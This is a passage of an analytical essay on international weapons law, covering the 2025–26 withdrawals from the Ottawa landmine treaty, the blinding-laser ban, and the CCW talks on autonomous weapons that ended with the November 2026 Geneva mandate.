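The wording of the Ottawa treaty has held up well, but some governments no longer want to be bound by it. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). All five cited the threat they saw from Russia, which had never joined the treaty and had used mines widely in Ukraine. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also planned to start producing mines.

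The treaty does not let a state complete its withdrawal while it is at war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would "suspend" the treaty instead. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey, called this unlawful. The other parties also rejected it, affirming at their meeting that December that the treaty allows no suspension. UN News (2025) reported signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, including mines apparently dropped by drones. The drafters presumably wanted to keep governments from leaving just when mines became tempting, but the limit on withdrawal does not seem to have stopped Ukraine from using them.

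In their final report, the states that stayed in the treaty expressed only "regret" at the five departures. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. The United States, which had never joined the treaty but had for years kept close to its terms, was also moving away from them. On 2 December 2025, Abramson writes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded a policy limiting American use of mines and gave commanders the power to decide where to lay mines that deactivate themselves.

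As of late November 2026 the treaty had 162 parties, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Lebanon had joined and the five had left, but most of the world's states were still parties. The five remain parties to the CCW's amended protocol on mines, so they have gone from a ban back to the restrictions of 1996, which still require them to record and mark their minefields and take precautions for civilians.

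It is too early to know how many casualties the withdrawals will cause. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and links the figure to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But none of the withdrawals took effect before the last week of that year. The two largest country totals in the ABC News report are 1,891 casualties in Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, and 1,602 in Syria, where people were returning to mined land after the fall of the Assad government. The decisions of the governments near Russia are the strongest evidence that the ban is weakening, and the casualty figures do not yet add much to it.

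### Blinding lasers, banned early

Liivoja cites the ban on blinding lasers as a rare case of governments making a rule before a weapon spread. States adopted it in October 1995 as another protocol to the CCW. Sarah Percy and Neil Renic (2025) tell its history in *A matter of time*, an *International Affairs* article about attempts to regulate weapons before armies have used them much.

Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, but the proposal failed at first because most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Campaigners had no victims of lasers to point to, so a 1994 pamphlet by the International Committee of the Red Cross compared lasers with the gas that had blinded soldiers in 1918. Early in 1995, manufacturers advertised two laser weapons that could blind people, and ministries began to take the matter seriously. The United States cancelled its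 own research programme and backed the negotiations.

The protocol bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The drafters seem to have learned from 1899, since a manufacturer cannot avoid the ban by adding a second use, as German shell-makers did with shrapnel. The ban still does not cover lasers that dazzle temporarily, or accidental blinding by a laser that a soldier uses to measure range.

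No army is known to have fielded blinding lasers on any scale since the ban. It is hard to judge how much of that is due to the protocol because, as Percy and Renic acknowledge, governments also saw little military use for these weapons. Liivoja cites a 1994 article by Chris af Jochnick and Roger Normand that takes a much bleaker view of such bans in general, arguing that the law of war has mostly banned what armies did not need. The laser ban does not refute that argument, but the two weapons on sale in 1995 suggest that somebody expected a market, and the ban probably helped to close it.

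The other two cases in the study had weaker starts. Nineteen states signed the 1868 declaration against exploding bullets. Britain insisted that it apply only to wars among the signatories, which left Britain free to use the bullets in its colonies. In the 1890s Britain began making the dum-dum, a bullet that expanded in the body without exploding. The government could truthfully say that the declaration did not cover the dum-dum, but struggled to explain how the bullet respected the declaration's spirit. The declaration still made it easier to ban expanding bullets, because other governments used it to argue for a ban at The Hague in 1899. Britain gave way by 1907.

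Early attempts to regulate bombardment from the air failed for much longer. In 1899 governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles from balloons. They did not generally renew it in 1907, and detailed rules that jurists drafted in 1923 never became a treaty. All the main belligerents of the Second World War bombed cities. Percy and Renic nonetheless see value in these attempts, because governments felt they had to justify the raids and because later lawyers had something to build on. In 1963 a Tokyo court relied on the 1923 rules when it considered the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

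From this they conclude that lawyers should judge an early rule both by whether it restrained the weapon and by what it contributed to later law. They are right that a rule shouldn't be written off after its first failure, but the second test is very easy to pass, because almost any later rule will owe something to an earlier one. In the case of bombing, the later law took nearly eighty years to arrive. They also chose cases in which further law eventually followed, so the study can't show how often an early failure is followed by no further law.

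### Do objections fade?

The historian Geoffrey Best, whom Liivoja also cites, was less hopeful about such rules. In his view, people denounce a new weapon while only their enemies have it, but their objections fade once they acquire it themselves, and the law then adapts to the weapon.

Britain's response to gas fits the first part almost perfectly. Its commander, Sir John French, condemned the attack at Ypres and at once asked London for the means to retaliate. Five months later, British troops released chlorine at Loos. The law fits less well. By 1918 every major army had gas, so on Best's account the rules should have relaxed, yet the 1925 protocol was stricter than the declaration it replaced. One could answer that the protocol did adapt, since it let states keep their gas and, with the right reservation, retaliate with it. That answer doesn't work for the Chemical Weapons Convention.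 The United States and Russia had the world's largest stockpiles when they agreed to it, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stocks that any party had declared.

Best's account fits landmines for about a century. The objections of 1862 faded, armies everywhere adopted the weapon, and the 1980 protocol accepted it subject to conditions. Then governments with large stocks of mines gave them up, including Canada, which destroyed 92,551. Best's account does not explain this well because it assumes that the objectors are rival armies. Many objectors in the 1990s were surgeons, mine clearers and aid workers, who were never going to acquire mines and so had no reason to stop objecting. The recent withdrawals are closer to Best's pattern, but in reverse order. Finland and Poland first dropped their objections, because a neighbour had mines, and then set about reacquiring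 them.

Lasers barely test Best's claim, since hardly anyone acquired them. The balloon ban is a better test, and there governments' positions closely followed their prospects in the air. Britain refused to ratify the ban in 1899, when some British officers hoped that bombing would make up for a small army. By 1907 Britain feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy and wanted the ban extended, while France, Germany and Italy, which had moved ahead in aeronautics, opposed it. Best's claim works well for aircraft, which no major power thought it could do without, but less well for gas, which most armies eventually decided they could spare.

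## Autonomous weapons: what the historical cases can and cannot show

In the 2016 article, Liivoja mentions autonomous weapons only in passing and draws no lessons for them from gas, mines or lasers. Liivoja took up such comparisons in later work, after the Group of Governmental Experts began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2017.

### Why cluster munitions are a poor comparison

In August 2018, a round of those talks ended with agreement only to continue them. Supporters of a ban argued that governments did not need a precise definition before negotiating, and cited the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets, some of which fail to explode on landing and kill civilians later. Governments knew roughly what they wanted to ban and settled the exact definition during the negotiations.

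Liivoja (2018), in *Why it's so hard to reach an international agreement on killer robots*, accepted this history but rejected the comparison. Diplomats could separate banned cluster munitions from permitted ones by technical criteria, such as the number and weight of the bomblets. For autonomous weapons, governments had not agreed even on what kind of criteria to use. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja, in *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems*, which summarises their 2021 book chapter, attributed the difficulty to the experts having to consider functions that any weapon might have, whereas earlier treaties dealt with particular types of weapon. In 2018 China described an autonomous weapon as a system that could learn and expand its abilities beyond human expectations, while others included missiles that had been in service for decades.

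The experts have since narrowed the problem. They adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting addressed by their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The report covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, except when the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time, according to a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). This settles fairly well what the talks are about, but not which of these weapons should be illegal, so Liivoja's objection still has force.

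The cluster munitions treaty exempts munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to destroy and deactivate itself. A bomblet that finds its own target has limited autonomy, and the negotiators counted that in its favour.

### Evidence of harm and of benefit

Campaigners often cite the early ban on blinding lasers as a model. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja answer that governments have mostly regulated weapons whose harm they could demonstrate or clearly predict. They think lasers fit this pattern, because early evidence of what laser devices did on the battlefield allowed reliable predictions. If autonomous weapons do not exist yet, their opponents can point only to risks.

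This seems right about lasers, because doctors already knew what a laser beam does to a retina, and the injury is much the same in any war. An autonomous weapon has no characteristic injury. Its main harm would come from attacking the wrong people, and how often that happened would be much harder to predict from a test, because it would depend on the software, the surroundings and the enemy's attempts to deceive the weapon.

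The evidence has grown since 2021, though much of it concerns drones in general. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but adds that humans remain in control of such weapons for now. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few instances, but that such use is not widespread. Nicole van Rooijen, director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, told AFP that armies are already using autonomous technology in battle and that delay puts civilians at risk (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). This counters the claim that the weapons are hypothetical, but it is still hard to say how many deaths result from autonomy itself.

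Jevglevskaja and Liivoja also complain that the experts examined the risks of autonomy in detail but barely mentioned its possible benefits, such as greater accuracy in some contexts. In earlier disputes, defenders of chemical weapons argued that gas killed or permanently injured a smaller share of its victims than other weapons did, and the United States defended cluster munitions on humanitarian grounds in 2006. Liivoja had already discussed such appeals to humanity, both for and against weapons bans, in a talk called *The Better Instincts of Humanity*. The 2021 chapter even suggests that the benefits of an autonomous weapon might sometimes make its use a legal or ethical duty.

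Human Rights Watch, by contrast, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people in a statement on the experts' draft, citing algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity. Better engineering might reduce the bias, but it would not address the loss of dignity when a machine selects a person to kill. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told NPR that technology could not fix this ethical problem.

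Liivoja noted in 2018 that some governments judge a weapon by its results, while others think some weapons should be off limits whatever the results. Evidence of accuracy cannot settle that disagreement, but it can help decide how broad a ban should be. The systems with the longest record shoot at missiles and vehicles. Their record is a good reason not to ban all autonomous weapons, but it provides little evidence about weapons that seek out people.

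### Weapons reviews

Governments disagreed about a treaty but found it easier to agree on weapons reviews, the legal checks under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. In a 2024 contribution to the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, Liivoja argued that more widespread and sophisticated reviews might be the first tangible, if unexpected, result of the talks.

In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed a principle that closely followed Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. It referred to states' obligations under international law in general, so that governments outside the protocol could accept it. By 2023 the experts had also agreed on what a reviewer should consider, including the weapon's technical performance, its intended use and the types of target it might attack.

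Supporters of a ban were wary of legal reviews of weapons at first, and Liivoja grants that they had good reasons. Only a handful of states seemed to conduct reviews, fewer published them, and each applied its own reading of the law. The governments that talked most about reviews were also, at least initially, firmly against new binding rules. But Liivoja thinks it is a mistake to treat reviews and a treaty as alternatives, because a reviewer has to apply any treaty the state has joined. A lawyer can usually tell easily whether a device is an anti-personnel mine, but it is much harder to judge whether an autonomous weapon is predictable or leaves its operator enough control. A treaty that depended on those judgments would achieve little without competent reviews.

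Human Rights Watch also treats reviews as important. It objected to wording in the draft that seemed to separate reviews from states' legal obligations, since many states already have a duty to conduct them. But it wanted specific prohibitions as well.

Liivoja, who has attended the talks with academic and government delegations, is cautious about how much they have achieved. Estonia and Finland formalised their review procedures during the talks, and France issued instructions for reviewers, but the talks may not have been the reason. A review can also be no stricter than the rules the state accepts. Until January 2026, the Ottawa treaty would have required a Finnish reviewer to reject an anti-personnel mine, but since Finland's withdrawal a reviewer could approve one that met the weaker CCW rules.

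### How new is autonomy?

Autonomy in weapons is older than the campaign against it. Liivoja pointed out in 2018 that navies had used automatic close-in guns since the 1970s. Once the crew switches on a gun such as the American Phalanx, it can shoot down incoming missiles without anyone pulling a trigger. Armies use versions on land to protect bases. Sensor-fuzed weapons, which a crew fires in the general direction of the enemy, use preset criteria to find individual targets. None of these weapons had caused much controversy. Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, finds autonomy in an even simpler weapon, the landmine, which engages its target with no human involvement and can barely identify it.

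The 2016 article's description of landmines as "newly controversial" also fits drones. Armed forces used remote-controlled aircraft in the Second World War, and the United States flew unmanned reconnaissance aircraft over Vietnam. Drones became a major legal controversy only in the 2000s, when the United States began using them to kill suspected terrorists far from conventional battlefields. Much of the argument was about those killings, which would have raised many of the same questions if crewed aircraft had carried them out.

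Autonomous weapons are an old idea, but as with mines, low cost and new uses may be changing the problem. Phalanx is an expensive gun that protects a ship from missiles, usually with few civilians nearby. A cheap drone that searches a town for people performs a related function, but its mistakes are much more likely to kill civilians. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that even individuals and criminal groups could buy or build some autonomous weapons.

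Kalpouzos, a legal scholar, sees autonomy as intensifying an old trend rather than as a paradigm change. On this account, people use military technology to gain an advantage over the enemy by fighting from a distance, and to overcome their own limits by replacing fallible human judgement with something supposedly more rational. Kalpouzos doubts that a ban would succeed and thinks it may address the wrong problem, but is also dissatisfied with lawyers who ask only whether new weapons are compatible with existing rules. Kalpouzos would prefer a law of war that relies on human judgement in particular situations and cannot be reduced to an algorithm.

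Autonomous weapons do continue earlier developments, but that does not make autonomy a minor change for the law. Muskets and drones both put distance between enemies, yet a soldier with a musket still decides when to fire and can refuse. Kalpouzos's own argument gives that decision great weight. Even a small engineering change could therefore have large legal consequences if it removes the person whose judgement the law relies on.

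It is too early to test this against Liivoja's two-step mechanism, in which a technology must change ordinary fighting before it changes the general rules. Drones may already have changed ordinary fighting, but autonomy has not. The experts' report is more consistent with the rival explanation that the general rules are now broad enough to cover new weapons. 日本時事新聞 reports that, according to the ICRC, the experts mostly confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. However, a group that works by consensus tends to fall back on rules its members already accept, so the report is weak evidence that those rules are enough.

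### Trying out two wordings

The trade-off between narrow and broad wording that the 2016 article describes also applies to two possible rules on autonomous weapons. The application that follows is not Liivoja's.

Suppose a treaty banned "fully autonomous" weapons. Kalpouzos reproduces a five-level scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey that helps show what the ban might cover. At level three, a program selects the target and a human must approve the attack. At level four, the human has only a limited time to veto it, and at level five no human is involved. If the ban covered only level five, a manufacturer could evade it by adding a button that gave the operator half a second to veto an attack, much as German shell-makers had added shrapnel. A ban that used China's 2018 description might cover no existing weapon. A wider definition would cover Phalanx unless the drafters exempted it.

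An inspector would learn much less by opening a drone than by opening a gas shell. The drone would contain a camera, a processor and a radio, all of which a remotely piloted drone may also have. The relevant difference would be in the software, which the owner could change after the inspector left. A ban on full autonomy might therefore be both easy to evade and hard to verify, so narrow wording would lose its usual advantage of making a ban easier to verify.

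The treaty could instead require human control. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, reported that the draft under discussion that March proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control". The half-second button would not satisfy this duty, because nobody can exercise much judgement in half a second. But an outsider checking compliance would need to know what the operator saw and how long they had to decide, and the attacking army would hold most of that evidence.

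Governments could also get around the duty by interpreting it loosely. Liivoja noted in 2018 that a strict idea of control would require a conscious, real-time decision about each target, which would cast doubt on the ship guns. If control meant being able to stop a weapon until it hit, even spears and bullets would not count as controlled. On a looser view, people control a weapon by designing, testing and programming it, and a government could then claim to control almost any weapon. Human Rights Watch wanted the text to make clear that weapons without meaningful human control were prohibited. It also wanted the drafters to restore a deleted requirement that the effects of autonomous weapons be adequately predictable and explainable to their users.

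A treaty on autonomous weapons could copy the two layers of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with a general duty of human control and a list for inspectors to monitor, but it is not obvious what the list would contain. Unlike a chemical's composition, a targeting program can change with every update, so a list of named systems would soon be out of date.

A list of uses would probably last longer, and might include attacks on people, operations in populated areas, and searches that exceed a set area or duration. The experts' report already calls for suitable limits on the types of target, the duration and the area, but governments would have to agree on figures. Outsiders could estimate a drone's range and flight time from the aircraft itself, but they would need the software or the records of the attack to find out what it was searching for.

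The treaty could therefore also list documents that states must keep, such as weapons reviews, test results and attack logs, and require states to show them to investigators after a suspected breach. Many governments would resist. Liivoja notes in a 2024 article that even when the experts mildly encouraged states to share good practice on reviews, they had to allow for concerns about military and commercial secrets. Without such access, though, the list would do little to help verify that states were meeting the general duty.

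### Geneva, November 2026

The parties to the CCW had resolved few of these questions when they met in Geneva for their Seventh Review Conference on 16 November 2026. Since 2023 the experts' task had been to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The conference had to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty.

Most governments wanted the CCW parties to begin negotiations. On 29 October, 163 states had voted to call for this in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where decisions need only a majority. Five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus), and China was among nine that abstained. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference.

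Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority early in the week backed a slower plan for a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029 and a report to the next review conference in 2031. It argued that governments could update such a document more easily and implement it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

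Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted one, so they had to hold the talks informally. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany favoured an "international instrument" over a binding protocol.

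According to Løvold, the text at about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and that phrase. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of binding rules had softened their positions because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30.

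The mandate they adopted is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding in advance whether it will be binding. According to 日本時事新聞, the instrument should set out how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how states can implement it. The experts must also recommend its legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and must report to the parties' annual meeting in 2028. Because they must adopt the report by consensus, a single government can block a recommendation for a protocol.

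The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". There has been some progress, since the experts will now draft an instrument rather than just its elements. But the new mandate commits nobody to binding rules, more than a decade after the CCW parties first discussed autonomous weapons.

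In 2018 Liivoja disputed the claim that a few powerful states, particularly the United States and Russia, were blocking progress, and argued that the disagreement was much broader. That is now a less accurate account of who opposes binding rules. Liivoja counted about two dozen governments in favour of a ban at the time, whereas 98 supported a binding instrument in November 2026. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a binding instrument need not ban much. Russia's refusal was decisive in the last hours, but the resistance that the EU diplomats described went beyond Russia and the United States, and at least thirty of the CCW's 128 parties were not among the 98.

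Liivoja's claim holds up better on what the rules should contain. The ICRC reported that the experts had failed to agree on the substance of any prohibitions or restrictions. The ICRC wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was not in the experts' final text. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the next two years should clarify which weapons the law can forbid and which it can only regulate. Eight years earlier, Liivoja had identified much the same question as unresolved.

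Supporters of a treaty could try to get around the consensus requirement. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which any party may propose a protocol and a majority of the parties, at least 65, can require a negotiating conference open to all states. It is less clear whether that conference could adopt a protocol over Russian or American objections. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might pursue a treaty outside the CCW, as Canada and others did with landmines. Such a treaty would bind only states that joined, and the governments that resisted binding rules in Geneva would probably stay out.
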